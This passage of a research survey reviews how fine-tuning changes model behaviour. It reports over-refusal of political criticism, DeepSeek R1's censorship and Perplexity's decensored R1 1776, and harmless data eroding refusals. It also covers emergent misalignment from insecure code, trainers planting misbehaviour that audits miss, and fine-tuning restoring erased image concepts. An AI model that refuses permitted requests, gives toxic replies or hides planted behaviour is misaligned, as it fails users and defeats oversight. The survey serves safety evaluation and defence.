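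Perplexity tested the fine-tuned model on more than 1,000 prompts, with people and language models as judges. The judges rated every reply uncensored, whereas the original R1 had censored about 85% of its replies. The two versions scored almost the same on general benchmarks. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes the new model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual", which is a broader claim than saying that it answers the prompts.

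Two groups of outside researchers checked Perplexity's retrained model. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined a smaller version with 70 billion parameters. This version began as Meta's Llama 3.3, which answered questions on the Chinese political topics tested. After DeepSeek fine-tuned it for reasoning, it refused them. Perplexity then retrained it, and at full precision it answered them again. But an 8-bit copy, with the weights rounded to save memory, refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision version answered, including questions about Tiananmen Square.

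A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company had evaluated the full-precision model during development and then deployed the rounded 8-bit copy commercially. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

A plausible cause is that the retraining changed weights by less than one rounding step. In a format that stores values between −1 and 1 in 256 steps, each step is about 0.008 wide. If retraining moves a weight by 0.002, the rounded value stays the same about three times in four and otherwise moves a whole step. Rounding would turn much of a fine correction into noise, while the older and larger changes would survive. Rager and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their advice to audit the exact version that people will use doesn't depend on it.

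In the other check, Naseh and colleagues sent all 10,030 prompts to R1 1776 through Perplexity's service and found no censored reply. This was a better result for Perplexity than Rager and colleagues had found, but the two groups may have tested different versions of the model, or Naseh and colleagues may have queried it after the fix. They then had the original R1 answer 600 of the prompts and asked two OpenAI models to judge which model's answer was more factual. One judge preferred the original R1 in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08. According to the judge, he had been neither and had only signed the manifesto.

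Language models are imperfect judges of Chinese history, and the researchers compared Perplexity's model with answers obtained by their own method. The direction of the result is still believable because it resembles what happened to the models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Retraining taught R1 1776 to answer confidently and openly without giving it facts about obscure people.

Perplexity's published tests cover censored topics and reasoning, so they give only one of the two rates that XSTest requires. Rager and colleagues found that R1 1776 still refused requests about weapons, human trafficking and self-harm, but they list those refusals for the 8-bit copy, which also still refused political requests. It is therefore unknown whether the full-precision model lost any refusals that Perplexity wanted to keep.

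*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes R1 as a case study and concludes that its censorship is neither a removable layer over a neutral model nor a permanent property. Perplexity's retraining supports the second point, since it plainly changed the model's behaviour. Assessing the first point requires looking beyond refusals, because slant can enter a model well before anyone trains it to refuse. Fortune (2026) reports a study in *Nature* which found that Chinese state-controlled media gets into AI training data and can influence what models say about China. Political over-refusal is also not limited to Chinese developers. The same article reports that Meta's Oversight Board found models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise governments in countries that restrict political speech as governments in freer ones.

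### When harmless data weakens refusals

Perplexity set out to change what its model refused, but Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that people can also do this by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they fine-tuned two models on public collections of ordinary requests and helpful answers. The models were Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has open weights, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its own machines. Two of the collections, Alpaca and Dolly, consist of everyday writing and question-answering tasks, and a third, LLaVA-Instruct, pairs such tasks with images.

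To measure safety they wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that received a 5. After a single pass through the data:

| Model | Data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
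| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning Llama on Alpaca raised its fully harmful replies from 1 to 53 out of 330. Each model's starting rate varies between datasets because each dataset has its own system prompt, but Qi and colleagues used the same prompt before and after training, which avoids the confusion that XSTest exposed. Training deliberately on harmful examples had a much larger effect. In both models, safety declined more for fraud, economic harm, malware and political campaigning than for other categories, so an average can conceal a serious failure in one area.

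Qi and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may forget its safety training as its weights change, or training only on helpful answers may make it favour helping over declining. The 2024 work on opening words, by some of the same researchers, makes both more plausible, because either would only need to change the first few words of a reply.

This finding has held up on newer models in at least one respect. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals of harmful requests. It is much less clear how large the effect is in ordinary use.

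### Comparing models that can do the job

Qi and colleagues chose their data and training length without reference to any task that the finished model had to perform. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, working on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, object to this practice, which is common in the field. Someone who fine-tunes a model for school mathematics will try several settings and keep the version that solves the most problems. A safety measurement made on another version applies to a model that nobody would use. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore propose setting the capability goal first, then measuring safety on the version that best meets it.

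They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA adapters, using four combinations of settings and five passes through each data set. Four of the tasks had answers that a program could check. For safety they put 1,840 harmful questions to each version, and Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text, judged the replies. These are some of their results for the most accurate version of each model:

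| Model | Task and training examples | Accuracy, before and after | Harmful replies, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 1 billion | yes/no reading questions, 9,064 | 42.1% → 87.3% | 9.4% → 17.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | school mathematics, 7,473 | 45.9% → 68.5% | 5.1% → 6.9% |
| Llama, 8 billion | science with reasoning, 8,500 | 48.1% → 74.1% | 5.1% → 3.6% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | school mathematics, 7,473 | 57.7% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 8.5% |
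| Qwen, 8 billion | one-letter science answers, 2,201 | 86.4% → 91.0% | 6.8% → 35.8% |

The share of harmful replies rose in 11 of the 16 pairings of model and task and fell in the other five. Eight of the 11 increases were below three percentage points. These results are far milder than those from 2023, but the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable because the models, questions and judges differ.

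The last row is probably the least meaningful, although it appears to show the worst result. Its task trained models to reply with one letter. Llama Guard labelled many of those letters unsafe when they appeared under a harmful question, even though a single letter gives no harmful help. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that these labels reflect a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety. They recommend that researchers also report perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is according to another language model), since a high value suggests that the replies may be gibberish.

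Harmful replies generally became more frequent during the first and second passes through the data and less frequent later, while accuracy kept rising. By the final pass, only the smallest model was on average less safe than at the start. Qi and colleagues had stopped after one pass, so their main figures may come from a point when harmful replies were near their most frequent. Their longer runs are consistent with this, since further passes did not necessarily raise the harmfulness rate. They suspected that an overtrained model answers harmful questions badly too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say the reason for the later drop in harmful replies isn't yet clear.

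Even with the goal fixed, measured safety depended on the list of questions and the judge, so a single number for "safety after fine-tuning" is worth little without both. The 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on mathematics ended up safer than the original on one list of harmful questions and less safe on another. A judge that counts every answer to an unsafe question as a failure gave higher failure rates than one that counts only harmful answers, because a model can respond to a dangerous question with a warning and general information. For the smallest model, the two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions.

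### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In the experiments above, models misbehaved when asked for something harmful. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a different failure, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned several models on programming tasks in which the assistant's code contained security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise troubling responses to general prompts unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters.

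In control experiments, models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code did not develop the problem. Neither did models trained on insecure code when the request presented it as educational, for example as material for a security class. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself to cause the problem, which apparently depended on the situation the examples implied. An assistant that writes insecure code for a teacher is only doing as asked, but one that gives it to a user without warning behaves like someone careless or hostile, and training seems to have strengthened that general pattern.

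*Re-Emergent Misalignment* presents the result as an erosion of safety training, which would make it related to what Qi and colleagues saw. Erosion alone is an incomplete explanation, because if training on any code eroded safety training, the secure code used as a control should have had some of the same effect.

A refusal test could easily miss this failure, because it appears in response to ordinary prompts that no model should refuse. The implication for well-meaning users is less dramatic than the name suggests, because a firm's own old code will include some flaws, while Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on data in which flaws were the norm. Their experiment still gives a firm that fine-tunes on its own code a reason to check how the finished model answers everyday questions as well as how it writes code.

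### What a well-meaning user can do

The simplest remedy is to add examples of harmful requests with refusals to the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Alpaca collection:

| Safety examples added | Harmfulness rate after training |
| --- | --- |
| none | 31.8% |
| 250 | 21.8% |
| 500 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% |

The original model stood at 5.5%, so the best mixture undid a little under half of the damage, and doubling it to 1,000 examples did not help further. Qi and colleagues point out that the original safety training used reinforcement learning, which a few hundred worked examples may not be able to replace. Refusals in the training data could also teach a model to refuse more in general, a risk they did not measure here, so a user who adds refusals should check the safe prompts in XSTest too.

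Users can also change how the model trains. Qi and colleagues found that the settings recommended by the model's makers did less damage than more aggressive ones. The 2024 work modified the loss to limit changes to the opening words of a reply. This did better than mixing in examples, though on a different task and model.

Another method, SafeLoRA, corrects the adapter after training. It treats the difference between the pretrained and post-trained models' weights as the direction of safety. Where the new adapter departs too far from that direction, SafeLoRA keeps only the part that follows it. This needs no extra data, but it requires both versions of the weights. It also treats everything that post-training changed as safety, including the ability to follow instructions.

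Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA at their fixed capability goals, with mixed results. On mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama kept nearly all its accuracy (67.8% instead of 68.5%) while harmful replies fell from 6.9% to 3.2%. A version chosen purely for safety reduced harmful replies to 2.5%, but its accuracy was only 49.7%, barely above the untrained model's. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen improved in both accuracy and safety. The larger Qwen, trained on science questions, got worse in both, and its harmful replies rose from 5.7% to 9.7%. A user can't know in advance which result to expect, so a model fine-tuned with SafeLoRA still needs to be tested.

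Retesting is therefore the only measure that suits every case. It doesn't reduce harm by itself, but it shows whether to discard a version, and Qi and colleagues advise against releasing one that fails. The experiments suggest that the user should run the same questions with the same system prompt before and after training. The second test should use the file that will go into use, after any rounding. The questions should include safe prompts, unsafe prompts and some everyday conversation. If the model now replies only in letters or in yes and no, the user can rewrite the safety questions to fit that format, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose. Reading a sample of the replies takes little time and would have revealed the one-letter answers immediately.

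Retesting works best for people who trained the model themselves and want to know how the training changed it. It offers less assurance about a model modified by a stranger, because Qi and colleagues also showed that a trainer can plant misbehaviour that an ordinary audit doesn't trigger.

### From a test set to actual use

Small models are a sensible subject for these experiments because many people fine-tune them to avoid paying for large ones. But results for one size or family don't reliably predict results for another. In the Canadian study, the 1-billion-parameter model behaved differently from the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family, and emergent misalignment was much clearer in some models than in others. R1 1776, with 671 billion parameters, is more than 80 times the size of the largest model in the Canadian study.

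The tests are also limited by language, since XSTest consists of single English sentences and Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested only in English. A fine-tuned model might keep its refusals in English and lose them in Turkish, or the reverse, and these tests would not reveal the difference.

A harmfulness rate also does not measure how often harm occurs. If 16% of replies to 330 prohibited instructions are harmful, the number of harmful replies in a year still depends on how many users send such instructions, and users of a tool that summarises invoices may send none. A high rating from a judge does not establish that the advice would work, or that the reader could not have found it elsewhere. Researchers would need records of real use to learn these things, and the developer of a downloaded model gets no such records from people who run it on their own computers.

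Most language model products consist of more than the model's weights. Naseh and colleagues ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on their own machines, and it clearly refused only 13 of their 10,030 prompts. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's website, where the company had added some further layer of control that outsiders could not inspect or separate from the model's own behaviour.

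## Experiments on image models

Image models rarely refuse in words, so experiments have to score their pictures. Most people fine-tune these models to add something, such as a pet, a product or a drawing style, so most tests measure whether the addition looks right. Only some also check whether the model's other pictures changed.

### What a few photographs can teach

In 2022, Ruiz and colleagues tested DreamBooth on 30 subjects: 21 objects, such as backpacks and sunglasses, and nine animals. They fine-tuned a model on each subject, typically using three to five photographs. They wrote 25 prompts per subject, asking for new settings, outfits or materials, and generated four pictures per prompt, or 3,000 in all.

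They scored likeness with DINO, a network that converts a picture into a list of numbers. The score is the average similarity between the lists for generated pictures and those for real photographs of the subject. They scored the match to the prompt with CLIP, which can compare a picture with a text. CLIP can also compare two pictures, but because it was trained on captions, it may not distinguish one yellow clock from another.

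| Pictures | Likeness to the subject (DINO) | Match to the prompt (CLIP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real photographs | 0.774 | n/a |
| DreamBooth on Imagen, a Google model | 0.696 | 0.306 |
| DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion | 0.668 | 0.305 |
| Textual inversion on Stable Diffusion | 0.569 | 0.255 |

Photographs of the same object score only 0.774 for likeness to each other because they differ in angle and lighting, so 0.774 is a rough ceiling. On Stable Diffusion, people could see the 0.1 gap between DreamBooth and textual inversion. When 72 participants compared pairs of pictures, they preferred DreamBooth for likeness in 68% of cases and textual inversion in 22%. For match to the prompt, they preferred DreamBooth in 81% of cases and textual inversion in 12%. Textual inversion leaves the image network unchanged, which seems to be why its likeness is lower.

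DreamBooth relies heavily on what the model learned before fine-tuning. With the correct class noun in the training captions ("a [V] backpack"), the likeness score on a small set of subjects was 0.744. It fell to 0.454 with a wrong noun and 0.303 with no noun. When Ruiz and colleagues labelled a backpack as a can, the model sometimes generated a cylindrical backpack.

Mixing the model's own pictures of the class into the training data also reduced language drift. The resemblance between other members of the class and the user's subject fell from 0.664 to 0.493, while likeness to the subject itself fell slightly, from 0.712 to 0.684. A backpack could still change colour to match its surroundings, and a prompt close to the original setting could still produce a near copy of a training photograph.

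### The same task on newer models

Later papers report higher likeness scores, but scores from different papers can't be compared directly. UNO is a newer method that takes a reference picture along with the prompt and needs no training for each subject. On the DreamBench benchmark, *FocusDPO* (2025) reports a likeness score of 0.760 for UNO, while *PSR* (2025) reports 0.492. With further training, *FocusDPO* raises UNO's score to 0.802, which is higher than real photographs scored in 2022. A generated picture can hardly be more faithful to a subject than real photographs of it, so either the scoring differs or the model is copying the pose and framing of its reference. The base model also matters. *Finetuning-Free Personalization of Text to Image Generation via Hypernetworks* (2025) notes that methods built on FLUX generally preserve a subject's details better, and that a fair comparison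 would need the same base model and the same amount of training.

It is unclear whether users still need to fine-tune at all. *Negative-Guided Subject Fidelity Optimization for Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Generation* (2025) reports that its method consistently beat DreamBooth without any training on the individual subject. *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026) finds that general-purpose add-ons for FLUX still need fine-tuning on the subject for a faithful result. Each paper favours the approach it proposes. A reference picture is probably enough for a user who needs a rough likeness, but fine-tuning may still be worthwhile when small details matter.

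*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) took DreamBooth adapters for FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and tried to imitate them with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's internal activity. The vector reproduced a subject's overall appearance but missed details such as the painted face of a toy cat. In a test with people's faces, each learned from ten images, it recovered 68% to 83% of the likeness that DreamBooth had added, while a LoRA adapter of the same size recovered 81% to 91%. Learning a new subject therefore appears to be one of the cases where fine-tuning adds some information to the model as well as redirecting what was already there.

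Users also face a trade-off between likeness and how well the image follows the prompt. When *Preserve and Personalize* (2025) trained DreamBooth in smaller steps, the prompt score rose from 0.279 to 0.310 and the likeness score fell from 0.603 to 0.571. Other model designs may have fewer side effects. *Personalized Text-to-Image Generation with Auto-Regressive Models* (2025) fine-tuned a model that builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes, and found neither language drift nor a loss of variety.

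Effects on unrelated subjects are harder to detect. *DriftScope* (Laria, Han et al., 2026) applied DreamBooth to Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and 3.5 and compared each fine-tuned model with its original, using the same prompts and starting noise. In one test, the model drew 240 pictures of each of 102 kinds of flower. The researchers averaged the pictures of each kind into a prototype, then used the prototypes to sort real photographs. If fine-tuning makes a model worse at drawing foxgloves, the foxglove prototype gets worse and the sorting becomes less accurate.

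For version 1.5 the average loss was only 2.9 percentage points, but the standard deviation was 12.2, so some changes were much larger than the average. Laria and colleagues conclude that most flowers were unaffected and a few were badly damaged. In their table, however, they describe the spread as variation between models fine-tuned on ten different subjects, which would mean that the damage depends on what the user adds.

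They also built a tool that searches for the words whose pictures changed most after training. For models trained on a dog, it returned "bible", "dragon" and "devil" in version 3.5, and "woman", "car" and "dog" itself in version 2.1. These results call for some caution, because in version 3.5 the pictures for the words ranked as most changed were on average as similar to the originals as the pictures for those ranked as least changed (0.81 in both cases). They support only the modest recommendation that users who add a dog also check some pictures of other things.

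### Correcting a default

When a prompt leaves a detail unspecified, an image model fills it in with whatever its training made likely. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, drew mostly white men when asked for a portrait of an electrical repairer. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the model to change such defaults.

Their training works on the model's own pictures:

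1. The model draws a batch of portraits for an occupation.
2. A classifier estimates the gender or racial group of each face.
3. The program chooses a target for each picture so that the batch as a whole approaches a chosen distribution, here an equal one, with as little change as possible.
4. Training moves the pictures towards their targets. Further terms in the loss penalise departures from what the original model would have drawn and keep the faces realistic.

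Shen and colleagues trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others, using separately trained classifiers. They measured imbalance as the average difference between the groups' shares. With two genders, 0 means an even split and 1 means that everyone pictured is the same gender. With four racial groups, the maximum is 0.5.

| What the training corrected | Gender imbalance | Racial imbalance |
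| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| gender | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| race | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| both together | 0.16 | 0.09 |

A gender imbalance of 0.67 means a split of about 84 to 16, and 0.16 means a split of 58 to 42. The original racial imbalance was close to the maximum.

The middle rows show that correcting one trait did not correct the other, and that training for racial balance made the gender balance slightly worse. Training on gender and race together also cut the share of people classified as older (roughly 40 and above) from 20.2% to 14.7%. When Shen and colleagues added a target of 25% for age, the share rose to 24.8% and the model kept its other gains. Someone who corrects a default therefore has to check traits that the training did not target.

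The effect was weaker for prompts unlike those in training. For 40 descriptions taken from real captions, with more varied styles and settings, racial imbalance fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. The classifiers also use crude categories, sorting everyone into two genders and four racial groups, one of which combines white, Middle Eastern and Latino people.

Training only five tokens, placed before the prompt, reduced gender imbalance to 0.24 with the rest of the model unchanged. As with textual inversion, this is possible only if the network could already draw women in these jobs but tended not to. Fine-tuning the image network scored about the same (0.22) but sometimes spoiled skin texture. It also produced faces that the classifier counted as one gender and people saw as the other. Shen and colleagues recommend changing the parts that process language, where training has less opportunity to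 improve the score by altering pixels.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Fine-tuning cannot bring out a default as easily when the model's original training data contained very little of the subject. In late 2022, for example, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, removed adult images from the training data for version 2.0. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, said an open model able to depict both children and sexual content could combine them, so one of the two had to be removed.

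A filter of this kind gives each picture a score, and the developer sets the score above which pictures are removed. A cautious threshold also removes harmless pictures, most likely those of people, since a beach photograph resembles adult material more than a photograph of a cathedral does. In a hypothetical set of a million pictures of people, 20,000 of them adult, a filter that catches 99% of the adult pictures and wrongly flags a quarter of the rest would delete 19,800 adult pictures and 245,000 harmless ones.

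Something similar happened to version 2.0. Stability AI wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Architecture and landscapes had improved, but users "had to work harder to get similar results generating people". Within weeks, the company responded to complaints by loosening the filter, which still removed adult content but made fewer false detections, and training version 2.0 further on the newly filtered data. It reported that the resulting version 2.1 produced better anatomy and hands.

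This sequence resembles an experiment, since the developer tightened a filter, saw a side effect, then loosened the filter and saw the side effect shrink. It supports the view that filtering removes more than its target, and that a model draws badly what was rare in its training data. The improvement also shows that further training can supply some of what an earlier filter removed, at least for a developer with a large image collection.

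But comparing versions 1 and 2 can't show how much of the change came from the filter, because Stability AI also replaced the text encoder and broadened the data. Users found that adding a popular artist's name to a prompt no longer produced that artist's style, and some accused the company of having removed artists' work. According to The Decoder, Mostaque denied this and attributed the loss to the new encoder, whose training data contained far fewer artists and celebrities than its predecessor's.

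Versions 2.0 and 2.1 are easier to compare because both use the new encoder, but Stability AI says 2.1 also had more data, more training and less restrictive filtering. Training another version for just as long on the strictly filtered data would have helped separate these effects. The company's announcement reports no such test, and no measurements of how well either version drew people. The episode is useful mainly as evidence of filtering's side effect, because the controlled study by Friedrich and colleagues, which varied the share of unsafe images in otherwise comparable collections, is much better evidence of how filtering affects unsafe output.

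Editing a finished model can have a similar side effect. Laria and colleagues examined a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 after a method called SPM had erased nudity from it. The words whose pictures changed most included "body", "goddess" and "woman". In their sorting test with everyday objects and animals, accuracy for one category fell by 18.9 percentage points, although the usual measures of overall picture quality barely changed.

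### Suppressed subjects that came back

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, tested whether users can unintentionally undo a concept erasure by fine-tuning. They suppressed a subject in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an existing erasure method, then fine-tuned the model on collections of cartoon pictures. Two showed characters from Pokémon and Naruto. A third contained drawings without nudity that the researchers chose for being close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

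Nudity, other harmful imagery and the style of Vincent van Gogh all returned after being suppressed. To test for nudity, Kim and colleagues prompted for it openly or by hinting, and used a detector to count the pictures with exposed body parts. The table covers ESD, the 2023 erasure method that works from a concept's name, and SDD, a more aggressive one. Both were applied as LoRA adapters.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After Pokémon or Naruto pictures (mean) | After borderline drawings |
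| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No erasure | 56.5% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| ESD, ordinary fine-tuning | 4.5% | 13.0% | 25.3% |
| ESD, with the proposed remedy | 4.5% | 4.9% | 8.5% |
| SDD, ordinary fine-tuning | 3.7% | 24.4% | 38.5% |
| SDD, with the proposed remedy | 3.7% | 1.5% | 2.3% |

The borderline drawings caused the largest increases, so the column for the two ordinary collections better indicates what an unsuspecting user might see. Even with those collections, the rate roughly tripled for ESD and rose more than sixfold for SDD.

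The top row is a control. In a model without any erasure, the same training slightly lowered the rate, so the cartoons made pictures more revealing only where there was a suppression to undo. The cartoons also contained no nudity that could have retaught the erased model the subject. This is strong evidence that erasure had hidden the subject but left the model able to draw it, as the wrapper account would predict.

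Kim and colleagues used different measures for harmful imagery and van Gogh's style. When they tested an ESD model with prompts for harmful imagery, an automatic classifier flagged 41.4% of the pictures as inappropriate. After ordinary fine-tuning with adapters, the average rose to 66.6%, compared with 82% for the model without erasure. For van Gogh, they requested ten famous paintings by title, made 50 pictures of each and used CLIP to score the match. The score rose from 0.171 to 0.199 after fine-tuning, so the style returned only partly. The model without erasure scored 0.313.

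The suppressed content did not always return. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues trained a cartoon adapter on a model whose erasure had changed all the weights directly, and the share of pictures classed as unsafe fell only from 9.2% to 8.9%. All these numbers come from prompts meant to elicit the suppressed content, so they do not measure how often an ordinary request would produce it. The detector also classified photographic pictures before training and cartoons after it, which may have affected its accuracy.

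Kim and colleagues found a harmless example in FLUX.1-dev, a newer model than Stable Diffusion 1.4. When prompts asked for signatures, only 3% of its pictures contained one. After fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures without signatures, 25% did. The model also produced more undressed figures after fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs had not published what it did to limit FLUX.1's output, so these results can't be traced to the failure of any particular safeguard.

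Unsafe pictures became more frequent almost as soon as training began, before the model had learned the cartoon style. Kim and colleagues suggest that this happened because the weights first drift back towards their state before erasure and only then adapt to the new pictures. When they subtracted the cartoon adapter's update from the model, nudity became rarer, so the adapter had apparently learned to reverse the safety training as well as to produce the style.

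Their remedy, Modular LoRA, keeps the two apart. The developer stores the erasure as a separate adapter, removes it while the user's adapter trains, and puts it back afterwards:

W* = W₀ + ΔW_safe + ΔW*_ft

W₀ is the original weights, ΔW_safe is the safety adapter, and ΔW*_ft is the user's adapter, trained without the safety adapter in place. The user's adapter therefore had no suppression to undo. After fine-tuning on ordinary cartoons, the remedy kept nudity near or below its starting level with both methods. It was less effective against other harmful imagery, which rose from 41.4% to 48.7%. In a DreamBooth test, likeness to the subject was no worse than with conventional training (0.492 against 0.479).

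Kim and colleagues call this an intermediate solution. Like the modified loss for language models, it suits a company that fine-tunes models for customers, but users who train downloaded weights can leave the safety adapter off.

Later, *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) similarly found that deliberate light fine-tuning could restore concepts that common methods had erased. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes efforts to immunise a model by altering its weights beforehand to resist unwanted fine-tuning.

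### Limits without refusals

These results resemble those for language models, where harmless examples also weakened safety training. But suppression is harder to notice in an image model because the model still produces a picture. In one case, Laria and colleagues found that after nudity was erased, the prompt word "boyfriend" produced a sketch instead of a portrait, and "seal" produced the outside of a house instead of the animal.

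In image models, the counterpart of over-refusal is drawing harmless subjects worse. Stable Diffusion 2.0 never declined to draw people, but it drew them less well because of a rule aimed at other content. Like XSTest for text, a fair test of a modified image model therefore needs to measure both how often the model produces what it shouldn't and how well it still draws harmless subjects close to the forbidden one. For nudity, those harmless subjects include swimmers, dancers and classical statues.

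Fine-tuning a model doesn't change a separate output checker, so a company that hosts the fine-tuned model can still use one to catch content that the training has restored. But a checker detects only the content its makers listed. The one that comes with Stable Diffusion wasn't built to detect artists' styles, so it would probably miss images in van Gogh's style if fine-tuning restored the model's ability to produce them.

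## What fine-tuning costs in capability and quality

Fine-tuning can also damage skills unrelated to refusals or forbidden subjects. A language model fine-tuned to draft contracts may get worse at arithmetic, and an image model fine-tuned on one dog may draw other dogs less well. Researchers call severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. The amount of loss depends on the method, the data and especially the size of the training steps, so users can partly control it.

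### How new training overwrites old skills

The fine-tuning loss measures only how well the model fits the new examples. Training a model on contracts may therefore change a weight used in arithmetic if the change makes the correct clause slightly more probable.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, estimate the damage with a standard approximation. Pretraining ends near a low point of the pretraining loss, where the slope is almost zero. If fine-tuning then changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, the loss on the old data rises by about

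½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

where H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Suppose one weight has a curvature of 100, another has a curvature of 1, and the two don't interact. Moving the first by 0.1 adds ½ × 100 × 0.1², or 0.5, to the old loss, while moving the second by 0.1 adds only 0.005. The new examples give no information about these curvatures, so training may move either weight. Doubling the change quadruples the damage, which is one reason why smaller training steps can help.

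### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

A LoRA adapter can make only a limited correction to each weight matrix, so it might both learn less and damage the model less. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by training Llama-2-7B on programming or mathematics, using either billions of tokens of raw text or a much smaller set of questions and answers. They measured forgetting by averaging scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

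| Training data | New skill (best score), full | New skill (best score), LoRA | Old skills late in training, full | Old skills late in training, LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program code, 20 billion tokens | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Mathematical text, up to 20 billion tokens | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

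These adapters had an unusually high rank of 256. On programming questions and answers, an adapter of that rank reached 49.8%, about the same as full fine-tuning at 49.7%, but one with a more typical rank of 16 reached only 35.8% after four passes through the data. Full fine-tuning had changed the weight matrices in a way that would need 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank to reproduce.

LoRA clearly preserved more than full fine-tuning in programming, but hardly more in mathematics. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that adapters caused less forgetting even when both methods fitted the new task equally well. However, at high learning rates, which make each training step larger, some adapters caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning did.

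Liu and colleagues think the learning rate explains most of the difference. Biderman and colleagues had used the rate that scored best on the new task for each method, whereas Liu and colleagues tried a range of rates and tested versions saved during training. In their experiments with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for every LoRA version there was a fully fine-tuned version that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. When they kept only the best rate for the new task, they reproduced the 2024 result.

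They confirmed their finding on Llama-2-7B only for mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning slightly ahead. The new evidence for programming, where LoRA had done best, comes only from GPT-2. LoRA probably protects old skills mainly by changing the model less, and a lower learning rate can do the same for full fine-tuning.

*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized data sets, but fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapter could store. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times higher, so a user who copies the setting from full fine-tuning will probably undertrain the adapter. Adapters on the attention matrices alone, the original recommendation, did worse than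 adapters of about the same size on the network's other layers.

In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter was enough. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information the training provides. If each attempt at a problem yields one bit (right or wrong), 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield 320,000 bits, far fewer than the roughly three million parameters in a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model.

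### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools. At equal scores on the new task, reinforcement learning left older skills nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them, most sharply after training on mathematics. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They included two safety tests in their measure of forgetting because fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

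Both groups point to where the training answers come from. In supervised fine-tuning a person or another model writes them, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes its own, so training tends to strengthen solutions that it already produced. Shenfeld and colleagues measure how far the new model has moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, calculated on prompts from the new task:

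KL = Σ p_original(y) × log [p_original(y) / p_new(y)]

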